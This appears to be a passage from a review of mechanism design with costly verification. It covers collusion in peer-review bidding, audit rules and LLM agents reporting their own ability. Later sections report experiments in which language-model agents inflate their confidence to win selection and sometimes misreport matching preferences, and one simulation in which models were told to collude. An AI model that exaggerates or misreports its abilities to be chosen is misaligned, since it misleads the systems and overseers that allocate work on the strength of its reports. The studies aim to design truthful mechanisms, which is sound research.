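| Target papers reviewed by at least one group member | 28–30% | 72–77% |
| Average score across all reviews, out of 10 | 4.34 | 4.47–4.72 |

Colluders scored their partners' papers about two points higher than honest reviewers of the same papers did. Since each paper had three reviews, its average rose by about 0.9 points when a partner reviewed it. The 30 papers with the highest average scores overlapped with an independent grader's top 30 about as much as before.

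Bids may have been unusually powerful in this simulation. The assignment rule added twice the bid to the text score, so the strongest bid contributed 4 points and the text score at most 1. The rule also used a simple greedy method with no lottery, so the study doesn't show how well a cap would have worked. The language models were told to collude, so the results show what collusion can achieve but not how many people would take part.

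### Conference rules in 2026

Conferences still use bidding despite these problems. NeurIPS told its 2026 reviewers that bids were important in assigning papers, and ICML, another machine-learning conference, also collected them. In 2025, NeurIPS warned that suspected deceit would lead to an ethics investigation and possible removal from future reviewing.

AAAI went further for its 2027 conference. In an August 2026 letter, it said it would ban two-cycles that result from mutual bids in the main assignment rounds and heavily penalise those that arise without such bids. Organisers will check any remaining two-cycles for scores that are unusual or that the reviews don't support. Anyone who arranges reciprocal reviews to inflate scores may have their papers rejected or be banned from AAAI conferences for several years.

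## Checking agents' claims at a cost

AAAI's organisers plan to examine suspicious reviews one by one, which takes time. A manager can likewise spend time interviewing a team that claims to be the best choice for a project, and a funding agency can pay experts to look into an applicant's progress. In some earlier mechanisms, the principal learned such information without spending time or money, from machines' running times or from whether a contractor finished the job. When an audit takes time or money, the principal has to decide whose claims to check and how often.

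The timing of a check also matters, mainly because it affects how much a liar can lose, as Dai and colleagues point out. A principal who checks before assigning a task can refuse it to anyone who lied. If the principal checks afterward, the liar has already had some of the benefit, and the principal can only take back what remains or withhold later tasks.

### One task that everyone wants

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, studied a principal with one desirable assignment to give, such as leading a prestigious project. Each agent knows how much the principal would gain by choosing that agent, and each wants the assignment regardless. The principal can't pay or charge the agents but can, at a cost, learn an agent's true value before deciding.

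Suppose a firm must give a project to unit A or unit B. The project's value under each unit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a check costs 8. If the firm believes the higher claim without checking, both units claim 100 and the firm gets 50 on average, the same as if it tossed a coin. If it always checks the higher claim, neither unit can gain by lying, and the firm gets 66.7 − 8 = 58.7 on average.

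The favored-agent rule does better. The firm names A as the favored agent and sets a threshold of 40. If B claims less than 40, A gets the project and the firm checks nobody. If B claims more, the firm checks whichever unit made the higher claim and gives that unit the project if its claim was true.

Neither unit can gain by lying. If B's value is below 40, it gets nothing by reporting honestly, and a false claim high enough to win would fail the check. If B claims less than 40, A wins whatever it reports, but if B claims more, A can win only by passing a check.

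| Rule | Average value of the project | Chance of a check | Average after the cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 50 | 0% | 50 |
| Always check the higher claim | 66.7 | 100% | 58.7 |
| A gets the project unless B claims more than 8 | 66.7 | 92% | 59.3 |
| A gets the project unless B claims more than 40 | 65.6 | 60% | 60.8 |

At the best threshold, the firm doesn't mind which way it decides. Giving the project to A unchecked yields 50. If B claims exactly 40, comparing the two units yields the average of 40 or A's value, whichever is higher, which is 58. The check then costs 8, which leaves 50 again. In general, if every check costs *c*, the threshold *t*\* solves

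E[max(*t*, *t*\*)] − *c* = E[*t*],

where *t* is the favored agent's value and E stands for the average. For values spread evenly from 0 to 100, *t*\* is √(200*c*). With a cost of 2, the threshold falls to 20. With a cost of 50, it reaches 100 and the firm stops checking.

Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that no rule does better. A check exposes every lie, so a false claim gives an agent the same chance of winning whatever its true value. Let *φ* be an agent's lowest chance of winning with an honest report, across all its possible values. If a claim wins with probability *p*, the principal must check it with probability at least *p* − *φ*. Otherwise, an agent whose honest report wins with probability *φ* would gain by making that claim falsely. A higher *φ* means fewer checks, but the principal must pass over better agents more often. In the example, A's *φ* is 40% and B's is zero.

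For a given threshold, the principal's payoff is linear in these guaranteed chances, so giving one agent the whole guarantee is optimal. If the agents are alike, the principal can choose the favored agent at random. In *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) gave a simpler proof that a threshold rule is optimal and showed that requiring only Bayesian incentive compatibility doesn't increase the principal's payoff.

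If agents differ, the principal favors the one with the highest *t*\* − *c*. Other things equal, an agent is more likely to be favored if its value tends to be higher, is more predictable or costs more to check. The favored agent may rarely get the task. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, rescaled here, the favored agent has an average value of 100 and is too expensive to check. Its rival's value lies anywhere between 99 and 199 and costs almost nothing to check. The rival gets the task whenever its value exceeds about 100, so the favored agent gets it just over 1% of the time.

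Agents may therefore try to make themselves hard to check. If B could raise the cost of checking its claims from 8 to 18, perhaps by keeping poor records, it would replace A as the favored agent. B's chance of getting the project would rise from 42% to 58%, and the firm's average payoff would fall from 60.8 to 59.6.

The principal also needs to know how the values are distributed. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) found that favored-agent rules remain optimal in the worst case when the principal is unsure of the distributions. But *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (Chen, Hu and Yang, 2022) showed that if the principal knows only each agent's average value, it can do no better in the worst case than to give the good to the agent with the highest average, without checking. This is because the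 agents might know no more than the principal does, in which case a check would reveal nothing useful.

The rule extends to several identical goods, with several favored agents instead of one. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) studies a principal who can make only a limited number of checks. With this limit, the best Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism no longer makes honesty each agent's best choice regardless of what the others report.

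All of this depends on agents wanting the task. Ben, who was trying to avoid task Z in the opening section, would get what he wanted if the principal caught him lying and excluded him. For unwanted work, the principal would have to give the task to whoever was caught lying to avoid it.

### Choosing among different assignments

In most of the cases so far, the tasks differ and agents care which one they get. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2015) covers these cases by treating each complete assignment as one of *m* possible outcomes. Each agent reports its benefit from every outcome, and the principal wants the outcome with the highest total benefit. If the principal can't use payments or checks and the benefits are unrestricted, no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than 1/*m* of the highest total.

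The Power mechanism picks an outcome at random, with each outcome's probability proportional to its total reported benefit raised to a power *ℓ*. If two outcomes have totals of 6 and 4, it picks the first 60% of the time when *ℓ* is 1, 69% when *ℓ* is 2 and 98% when *ℓ* is 10.

The principal then chooses whom to check by drawing *ℓ* agents with replacement, each time picking an agent with probability equal to that agent's share of the total for the chosen outcome. If all the checked agents told the truth, the outcome stands. Otherwise, the principal discards the liars' reports and starts again with the remaining agents.

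Suppose *ℓ* is 2 and the honest agents' totals are 6 for outcome P and 4 for outcome Q. A liar claims a benefit of 6 from Q and nothing from P, which raises Q's total to 10. The squared totals are now 36 for P and 100 for Q. Of Q's 100, pairs of honest agents account for 16, and pairs that include the liar account for 84. If the principal draws one of those 84, it catches the lie and starts again with odds of 36 to 16 in favor of P. Otherwise, the odds are also 36 to 16. The lie therefore leaves the odds the same as if the liar had not reported.

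An agent in effect chooses between reporting honestly and having no influence on the outcome. Influence usually helps, because it makes outcomes the agent likes more probable. It can hurt slightly, but with *ℓ* = ln(*m*)/*ε*, an honest agent always gets at least 1 − *ε* times the benefit it would get from any lie. The same *ℓ* guarantees a total benefit of at least 1 − *ε* times the highest possible.

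The punishment for lying is mild. Agents caught lying lose their say in the outcome but still receive whatever it gives them, so they can't escape an unwanted task by getting caught. The principal needs only a yes or no from each check, and the number of checks doesn't depend on the number of agents. A firm choosing among ten rosters for 1,000 employees needs about 23 checks to guarantee 90% of the benefit of the best roster.

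Two variants are fully truthful. One sometimes picks no outcome and needs on the order of ln(*m*)/*ε*² checks. The other needs about ln(*m*)/*ε* checks on average, but its possible loss is a fixed amount per agent instead of a share of the best total.

For ordinary assignment problems, however, the list of outcomes is very long. Ten agents can take ten tasks, one each, in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. The natural logarithm of this number is 15.1, so with *ε* = 0.1 the mechanism draws 151 names from a group of ten, and the bound doesn't reduce the number of checks. A principal who is going to check all ten agents can discard any false reports and pick the best assignment for the rest without a lottery. Larger teams don't help, because ln(*n*!) grows faster than *n*. The method saves checks only if the principal first narrows the choice to a short list, like the one for the robots, and has many more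 agents than checks.

### Why the number of checks must grow

Fotakis and colleagues proved that any truthful mechanism that guarantees a constant share of the best total needs on the order of log *m* checks, where *m* is the number of outcomes. Their proof uses one large group of agents for each outcome. An agent cares only about its own group's outcome, which it values at either 1 or almost nothing. In each group, the number of agents who value that outcome at 1 is zero with probability 1/2, one with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/8 and so on.

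Let *p*ₖ be the probability that a group's outcome wins when *k* of its members claim to value it at 1. A member who hardly values it could raise the probability from *p*ₖ₋₁ to *p*ₖ by joining them. To deter this, the mechanism must check each of the *k* members with probability at least *p*ₖ − *p*ₖ₋₁. Averaging over all possible *k* and adding up the groups gives

expected checks ≥ ½ (expected welfare − 1).

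With 1,024 groups, the group with the most members who value their outcome at 1 has about ten such members on average. A mechanism that achieves 90% of the optimum must therefore make at least four checks on average, while the Power mechanism draws up to about 70 names. Both numbers grow in proportion to log *m*.

These hard cases have far more agents than outcomes, so they don't show that assigning one task to each agent requires as many checks. A mechanism built for that problem might need fewer.

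### Which lies need checking

A principal with different tasks may also save effort by checking for fewer kinds of lies. In *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019) start with an assignment rule for which payments could make agents report truthfully, and ask which lies the principal must be able to detect to get truthful reports without payments.

Minimising total reported cost is such a rule. When it gives Ben task Z in the opening example, he would prefer X, which costs him 4 less. Monotonicity implies that a false report can get him X only if it says that X costs him at least 4 less than Z, as his claim that Z cost 10 did.

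The principal therefore doesn't need to check any report that makes none of Ben's preferences look stronger than they are. For example, Ben can't gain by saying that all three tasks cost him the same. This holds for rules without a lottery and for lotteries over truthful rules. Ceppi and colleagues found that far fewer lies are harmless under mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation.

### When the winner has already benefited

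A firm may learn how good an employee is only after hiring them. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, studied a principal who gives one prize to one of several similar agents and then learns the winner's true value at no cost. If the winner lied, the principal can destroy a fixed fraction of the winner's gain, for example by ending the contract early.

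Suppose this fraction is 75%. A liar keeps a quarter of the gain, so an agent who honestly reports a low value must be at least a quarter as likely to be chosen as if it had made the best possible claim, or it would do better by lying. The principal must therefore sometimes choose poor candidates and must also limit the chances of the best ones.

With values spread evenly from 0 to 100 and at least three agents, the best rule is to draw the winner at random from a shortlist. The principal lists every agent who claims more than 66.7 and adds each of the others with a probability of 7% when there are three agents, approaching 25% as the number of agents grows. If the list is empty, the principal draws from all the agents. An agent who falsely claims a high value is four times as likely to win but loses three quarters of the gain from winning, so lying leaves it no better off.

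With two agents, the principal can distinguish between them more finely. It accepts only claims between 44 and 78 and picks the agent with the higher claim, tossing a coin if they tie. An agent whose value is outside this range claims the nearer limit.

| Agents | Average value if the principal knew everything | Average value with a 75% penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 66.7 |
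| 10 | 90.9 | 66.7 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 66.7 |

Adding agents beyond three does not benefit the principal. Additional agents reduce an honest low-value agent's chance of winning, so the principal has to reduce the best agents' chances in proportion. If the principal checked claims before deciding, it could refuse a liar, and this limit on the best agents' chances would disappear.

*Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments* (Li, 2017) combines costly checks with limited penalties, again for a single good. With few agents, a single threshold is best, as with the favored-agent rule. With more agents, the principal also treats all claims above a second threshold alike. With enough agents, the two thresholds are equal and the rule becomes a shortlist.

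When checks cost more, the principal chooses at random among agents with a wider range of low values. This gives low-value agents a better chance of being chosen and less reason to exaggerate. Li found that when two groups have the same average value but one is more variable, a small contest favors the more predictable group and a large one favors the more variable group, which is more likely to contain an exceptional candidate.

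A principal who can fine agents as well as exclude them needs fewer checks. If all agents value the assignment equally and a fine hurts a liar as much as losing the assignment would, Ben-Porath and colleagues' analysis implies that the principal can make each check with probability 1/2 instead of 1. In the example with two units, this reduces the average cost of a check to 4, lowers the threshold from 40 to 28, and raises the firm's average payoff from 60.8 to 63.4.

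### Auditing the same agents repeatedly

A principal who deals with the same agents repeatedly can punish a liar by refusing them future tasks. Dai and colleagues studied *K* agents who compete for one resource in each of *T* rounds. Each agent's benefit from the resource varies between 0 and 1 from round to round, following a distribution unknown to the principal. The principal may audit the winner after each round but can't take the resource back. The principal wants to minimise regret, which is the total benefit lost compared with always choosing the agent who would benefit most.

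In their simplest mechanism, the highest report wins, the principal audits the winner with a fixed probability *p*, and anyone it catches lying is out for good. A lie gains an agent at most 1 in the current round but puts its whole future at risk with probability *p*. An agent that expects to gain more than 1/*p* in later rounds therefore tells the truth. Others may lie, but they have little left to win. Regret is at most *K*(*K* − 1)/*p*. With five agents and 10,000 rounds, this gives:

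| Audit probability | Expected audits | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 25 |

A fixed audit rate wastes audits on agents that have a lot to lose and deters the others too little. Dai and colleagues' adaptive mechanism adjusts the rate to what each agent stands to lose. In an idealised version, an agent that gains 0.2 per round on average has a 0.5% chance of being audited after a win with 1,000 rounds left, because it stands to lose 200 in future gains. The chance rises to 10% with 50 rounds left and 100% with five left.

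When an agent's future is worth less than 1, even an audit that is certain to happen can't deter it from lying. The agent may then lie and win, but the audit removes it, so each agent can do this only once. The audit rates rise slowly enough that the total number of audits grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

The principal doesn't know what an agent's future is worth, so it estimates this from how often the agent wins. Agents could try to distort the estimate, but the mechanism lets them flag it as wrong. If the estimate is too high, the principal audits that agent too rarely, and its rivals have a reason to object. If it is too low, the principal audits the agent too often, and the agent itself will object. After an objection, the principal restarts the estimate and audits every win by that agent in the meantime.

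With *K* agents and *T* rounds, the adaptive mechanism has an equilibrium with regret of at most *K*² and on the order of *K*³ log *T* / *c* audits, where *c* is a minimum benefit that at least one agent gets from the resource in every round. With five agents and *c* = 0.5, regret is at most 25, and *K*³ log *T* / *c* is about 2,300 for 10,000 rounds and 3,450 for a million. The actual number of audits also depends on an unspecified constant factor. To guarantee the same regret over a million rounds, the fixed-rate mechanism would need 800,000 audits.

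The fixed-rate guarantee holds in every equilibrium, whereas the adaptive one holds only in the equilibrium that Dai and colleagues constructed. They also assume that the agents know each other's distributions even though the principal doesn't. Both mechanisms hand out one resource per round, so they don't cover a principal who must divide a batch of different tasks.

Some regret is unavoidable because the principal can't punish a lie directly. If it could check claims before each decision, without limit, it could refuse every liar and always pick the best agent. Dai and colleagues proved that in some cases every mechanism has regret of at least order *K*, even if the principal knows the distributions and audits as often as it likes. In other cases, if the expected number of audits stays below a certain constant, regret is at least of order √(*T*/log *T*). Nobody knows whether the true minimum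 regret is closer to *K* or *K*², or whether a fixed number of audits could keep regret constant however long the relationship lasts.

### Audits that make mistakes

Real audits are not always accurate, and the effect depends on the kind of error. Suppose every agent can distort an audit by up to 0.1, for example by tidying up its accounts. Each then exaggerates by 0.1, so their order stays the same and the right agent still wins. Dai and colleagues showed that the adaptive mechanism keeps the same guarantees in this case, even if the principal doesn't know how large the distortion can be.

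Random errors do more damage, because they can permanently exclude an honest agent. If an audit gives an arbitrary result with probability *ε*, the bound on regret grows by a term of order *εK*³*T* log *T* / *c*, and honest behaviour is only approximately an equilibrium. Dai and colleagues suggest an error rate of at most 1/√*T*, which keeps the extra regret close to order √*T*. For 10,000 rounds, that is one error in 100 audits. At that rate, with five agents and *c* = 0.5, the extra term is still larger than all the welfare at stake unless the hidden constant is very small. The guarantee therefore becomes useful only over far more rounds or with much rarer errors.

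Ben-Porath and colleagues found that when the principal makes a single decision and checks first, the favored-agent rule remains nearly optimal if the check's errors are small. If checks reveal nothing, the principal should skip them and give the task to the agent with the highest average value. They left open what to do with moderately accurate checks.

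## Language-model agents reporting their own ability

A language-model agent is a program in which a model like the one behind ChatGPT decides what to do next and uses tools, such as a web browser, to do it. When a system splits a large job among several agents, one model can act as an orchestrator and assign the parts to the others. Alternatively, the system can assign them based on what the agents report about themselves, such as a list of skills, a confidence score or a bid in an auction.

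Agents from different companies often report their abilities as a list of skills. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in April 2025, gives each agent an "Agent Card", a file that lists its skills and the address where other programs can reach it. A card can list skills that the agent lacks. Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025), in *COALESCE*, describe these cards alongside older methods such as the Contract Net, and note that the protocol doesn't by itself solve the problem of verifying work.

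### Orchestrators and planners

In *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models assign work when no agent has a reason to lie. They first gave models tables of random costs and compared their answers with the Hungarian algorithm's. Larger models found the optimum more often but cost more to run. Some answers were invalid because they gave one agent two tasks, left a task out or invented a lower cost. A system that already has the costs in a table would do better to run the algorithm.

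The second test used CuisineWorld, a simulated kitchen in which agents fetch ingredients, cook them and deliver dishes before the orders expire. No cost table exists here, and an agent must take many steps before an order counts. An orchestrator chose every action for every agent. A planner instead wrote a general plan whenever an order arrived, finished or expired, and cheaper worker models chose their own actions. In a third arrangement, the workers had no plan. With six agents, the results included:

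| Who decides | Orders completed | Cost | Orders per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama workers alone | 40 | $26.00 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o orchestrates | 40 | $15.80 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o plans for Llama workers | 42 | $15.00 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.7 orchestrates | 98 | $27.10 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 plans for Llama workers | 77 | $15.90 | 4.8 |

The strongest model completed the most orders when it controlled everything, but planning gave better value because it used the expensive model less. Workers with a plan also spent less time idle. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the comparison between methods is more useful today than the scores.

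Amayuelas and colleagues then gave the Claude planner teams of workers with different abilities. The planner struggled to work out each worker's abilities during the game. When the researchers told it how often each worker's actions had succeeded in earlier runs, the team completed more orders per dollar, especially if it included weak workers. Like the Michigan office, the planner relied on records of past performance, which workers couldn't inflate by making claims.

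A platform that handles many requests can collect such records itself. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) predicts each agent's quality, speed and cost for each request and updates the predictions after every job. The predictions account for the lower cost of continuing a conversation when the agent still has the earlier part in memory. The platform then finds the best overall matching and charges clients VCG payments. In simulations, this reduced the average cost of a request by 35% and cut delays by a factor of up to 2.9. The proof of truthfulness covers only the clients' reports of what a job is worth to them, although the abstract claims truthful reports of capability. Liu and colleagues assume that the agents' costs are honest, because the platform can calculate them from prices and the amount of text processed.

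### An auction based on confidence

Past records help less when the tasks vary a great deal. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, ask each model how likely it is to succeed at the particular step on offer. A planner splits a question into steps, and each model states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The step goes to the model with the highest bid:

bid = *p*^*γ* − *β* × cost,

where *p* is the confidence after a correction, *γ* is at most 1 and makes differences near the top of the scale count for less, and *β* sets how much cost matters. Suppose *γ* is 1, and one model has a *p* of 0.80 and a cost of 0.9, while another has a *p* of 0.75 and a cost of 0.2. If *β* is 0.1, the cheaper model wins by 0.73 to 0.71. If *β* is 0.001, the more confident model wins.

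The correction is necessary because the models are overconfident. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.222 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.357 for Qwen3-14B. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng used benchmarks with known answers to learn, for each group of similar tasks, how often a model is right when it states a given confidence. This correction reduced Grok's gap to 0.023.

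They compared the auction, with and without the correction, with the better of the two models working alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or, for SPIQA, of answers that scored at least 0.8:

| Benchmark | Better model alone | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
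| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (figures in research papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

The auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks when it used the models' raw confidence, because overconfident models won steps they then got wrong. The correction made the biggest difference on SPIQA, where the two models had different strengths. Grok was better at finding the right figure and won 81% of those steps, while Qwen took over many of the harder reasoning steps.

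The auction contributed little to some of the other gains. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain from the correction there amounts to one more right answer. On MMLU-Pro, the auction accounted for 0.7 points of the 3.8-point gain. Splitting the questions into steps accounted for 1.9, and updating the correction with the true answers, which a real system rarely has, accounted for 1.2.

Agora makes no payments, and a model is no worse off if it loses an auction. If owners earned money for each task their agents won, the correction could stop working. For example, if the correction treats a stated confidence of 0.9 as a 70% chance of success, an owner could instruct its agent to state 0.99 instead, and the correction would be wrong until it had been updated with enough failures.

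### Paying agents to be selected

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models raise their reported confidence when doing so benefits them. Six agents, two each running on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed for two places on each of 200 web-search questions. Each agent first found documents and estimated how likely they were to be relevant. The researchers kept the documents and this estimate fixed, then asked for a final confidence report under three conditions. In the neutral condition, they only asked again. In the second, the prompt described a benefit for being selected. The third added a score for accuracy.

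| Condition | Average change relative to neutral | Crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit for selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit for selection and accuracy score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The last column covers agents whose first estimate put them below the cutoff for selection. Rewarding selection alone led almost all of them to report enough confidence to be selected. The accuracy score reduced the average increase in reported confidence by about two thirds, but half of these agents still crossed the cutoff.

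### Why an accuracy score is not enough

The accuracy score was a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent gets the highest score on average by reporting what it believes. If no other report does equally well, the rule is strictly proper. Zhou and colleagues used the Brier score, 1 − (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the documents prove relevant and 0 if they don't. An agent that believes the probability is *q* expects a score of

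1 − *q*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *q*)*r*² = 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *r* = *q*. An agent with a belief of 0.6 expects a score of 0.76 if it reports 0.6 and 0.72 if it reports 0.8. In general, exaggerating by *d* lowers the expected score by *d*², or by *ηd*² if the score is weighted by *η*.

This works if the score is the agent's only reward. Now suppose selection brings a benefit *b*, and the agent would have to exaggerate by *d* to be selected. Lying pays if

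*b* > *ηd*².

An agent gets the full benefit as soon as its report crosses the cutoff, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. An agent with a belief of 0.60 that needs to report 0.66 loses only 0.0036*η*. If *b* is 1, the weight *η* would have to be about 278 to deter it. Deterring an agent that needs to exaggerate by only 0.01 would require a weight of 10,000. Some agents will be close enough to the cutoff to gain by lying, however large the weight is.

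In the web-search experiments, *b* and *η* were both 1, so the penalty for raising a report even from 0 to 0.99 would have been smaller than the benefit of being selected. An agent that worked this out would have crossed the cutoff whenever it could, but only about half did. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of every available report, 75.3% crossed it under the same rule. The accuracy score had apparently restrained the models partly because they hadn't calculated how much they would gain by lying.

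### Audited pivot scoring

The simplest solution is compensated scoring, which Craig Boutilier proposed in 2011. A selected agent pays the system an amount equal to its benefit from selection. Its report then affects its net payoff only through the accuracy score, so it does best by reporting honestly.

Zhou and colleagues add two terms to this. Suppose the two leading agents report 0.9 and 0.7, and a third believes that its documents have a 60% chance of being relevant. The first place has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.631. If the third agent reports 0.71, it takes second place, and the mechanism adjusts its payoff as follows:

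1. The agent pays back the selection benefit of 1.
2. It pays a pivot charge for the harm to the other agents. It has pushed out an agent that reported 0.7, so it pays 0.631 × 0.7 = 0.442.
3. It receives the weight of its place if its documents prove relevant, which is worth 0.631 × 0.6 = 0.379 on average.
4. It receives the Brier score, which is 0.11² = 0.012 lower on average than with an honest report.

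The second and third terms together act as a Groves payment, so the agent loses whatever its lie takes away from the total value of the selection. The table compares its gain from reporting 0.71 instead of 0.6 under each rule:

| Rule | Gain from the lie |
|---|---|
| Benefit for selection | +1 |
| Benefit and accuracy score | +0.988 |
| Compensated scoring | −0.012 |
| Audited pivot scoring | −0.075 |

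The accuracy score is still necessary. Without it, the third agent could report anything below 0.7 and get the same payoff, so its report would reveal little about what it actually believes.

The third and fourth terms depend on whether the documents are relevant, which the system learns only through an audit. It audits each agent's documents with a fixed probability, by default 30%, whether or not it selected the agent. When it audits, it divides these two terms by 0.3, so their average is the same as if it always audited. Rarer audits make the payments more erratic. With an audit probability of 10%, their variance was 15 times as high as with full auditing, and the system audited nobody in more than half the rounds. The proof of truthfulness assumes that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round.

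Zhou and colleagues ran both mechanisms with the same six agents and the payoff tool. The tool didn't say which report was best, and the models chose their own:

| | Accuracy score only | Compensated scoring | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from first estimate | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Crossed the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Same selection as with first estimates | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
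| Chose a report with the highest payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |

The simpler mechanism produced the intended selection 7 percentage points more often, a statistically significant difference. Audited pivot scoring had a slightly better average Brier score. Since the tool had already done the calculations, these runs mainly tested whether a model would pick the highest number in a list.

The argument for the more complicated mechanism, audited pivot scoring, is that agents' mistakes change the selection less often. Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing the models' choices with a computer program that maximised each agent's payoff. Without errors, both mechanisms always gave the intended selection. With random errors in the payoffs, agents changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under audited pivot scoring, because such changes reduce an agent's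 payoff more under the second mechanism.

The same applies if the system misjudges the benefit. Suppose selection is worth 1.05 and the system takes back only 1. Under compensated scoring, the remaining 0.05 makes lying worthwhile for any agent within about 0.22 of the cutoff. For an agent trying to take second place under audited pivot scoring, the distance is only about 0.07. In the simulations, a 5% error reduced the share of intended selections to about 15% under compensated scoring and 46.5% under audited pivot scoring. Neither mechanism can correct for benefits the system doesn't know about, such as publicity for the agent's owner. Neither covers collusion or agents that change the work itself to influence their payoff.

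### Language models in matching markets

Mechanisms without payments also depend on whether agents recognise that honesty is best. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) ran markets that matched five applicants with five employers, schools or nurseries. GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash acted for the applicants. The researchers gave each agent a preference list and told it everyone else's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. They ran each combination of model, mechanism, setting and set of preferences 100 times.

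Besides deferred acceptance and random priority, the tests included an efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance. This version reruns the algorithm without the applications that displaced someone else but didn't get the applicant a place in the end. Applicants can get better matches this way, but they may also gain by misreporting their preferences.

| Mechanism | Truthful for applicants? | Honest rankings by models | Honest rankings by people |
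|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Random priority | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

In the first two rows, the people and the models had the same preferences and instructions. The human figures for random priority come from studies with different instructions, so that comparison is rougher. The models were more honest under the truthful mechanism than under the non-truthful one, and the reverse was true of people.

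The models didn't always behave as the theory predicts, though. Gemini gave honest rankings only about 70% to 90% of the time under top trading cycles, a truthful mechanism in which applicants swap their priorities at different places. It gave them more often under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism. GPT-5.2's rankings were less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules were the same.

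Hoshino and colleagues also let the agents negotiate freely for up to 30 rounds. They called a match stable if it had no justified envy and nobody would rather be unmatched. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of runs for every combination. When a computer paired the negotiators at random in each round, at most 60% of runs ended in a stable match. Stable matches were more common when applicants could choose whom to talk to, and sometimes as common as under deferred acceptance. Random priority produced a match that was Pareto optimal for the applicants in at least 99% of runs for every combination, while negotiation in random pairs did so in at most 46% of runs.

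### Misreporting, miscalibration and mistakes

A company that earns money each time its agent wins a task can train or instruct the agent to exaggerate. In the experiments above, the payoff was only a rule stated in the prompt. The models changed their reports in response to that rule, but this doesn't show that they would seek such benefits without being told about them. Some of their honesty may also come from remembering the mechanism. Hoshino and colleagues found that the models sometimes named it and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither.

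An agent's report could be too high because the agent is miscalibrated, is responding to the payoff or has misunderstood the rules. Comparing reports with results shows the error but not its cause. Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.9 on tasks that it completes 70% of the time, and raises this to 0.98 when being selected brings a reward. An error of 0.2 existed without the reward, and the reward added 0.08. A correction like Agora's can remove the first part if that part stays stable. To measure the second, researchers have to keep the work fixed and change only the payoff, as Zhou and colleagues did. Their neutral condition also mattered, because asking the models again without any reward moved their reports up or down by an average of 0.185.

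Researchers can identify mistakes by checking whether false reports help the models that make them. Under a mechanism that makes each round's acceptances final, as in the Harvard housing draw, models that misreported often got better matches than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, misreporting often left them worse off, even when some other false report would have helped them.

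*AgentSociety* (Kesari and Kesari, 2026) compared models' choices with the best possible strategy. Each agent knew its own competence and its neighbours' claims, and could keep a task or pass its vote to a neighbour. GPT-5-mini made the best choice about its vote 81% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 46%. Some models kept the task when a neighbour had claimed to be more competent, although passing on the vote would have given them a higher payoff. Miscalibration can't explain this, since the agents knew their own competence. Outside such experiments, agents have to estimate their competence, and Kesari and Kesari note that how well models can do this is still an open question.

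Better calibration doesn't always lead to better assignments. If every agent reports 0.5 and is right half the time, they are all perfectly calibrated, but the reports don't help the system choose between them. Zhou and colleagues found a milder case of this when they had agents discuss their estimates first. The average squared error of the estimates fell from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the selected agents' search results also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364 on a scale from 0 to 1.

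Another limit of the test is that it treats the agent's first estimate as its real belief, even though that estimate is also self-reported. If training has already taught a model to sound confident in order to be chosen, it will exaggerate in every condition, and changing the payoff in the prompt won't reveal the exaggeration.
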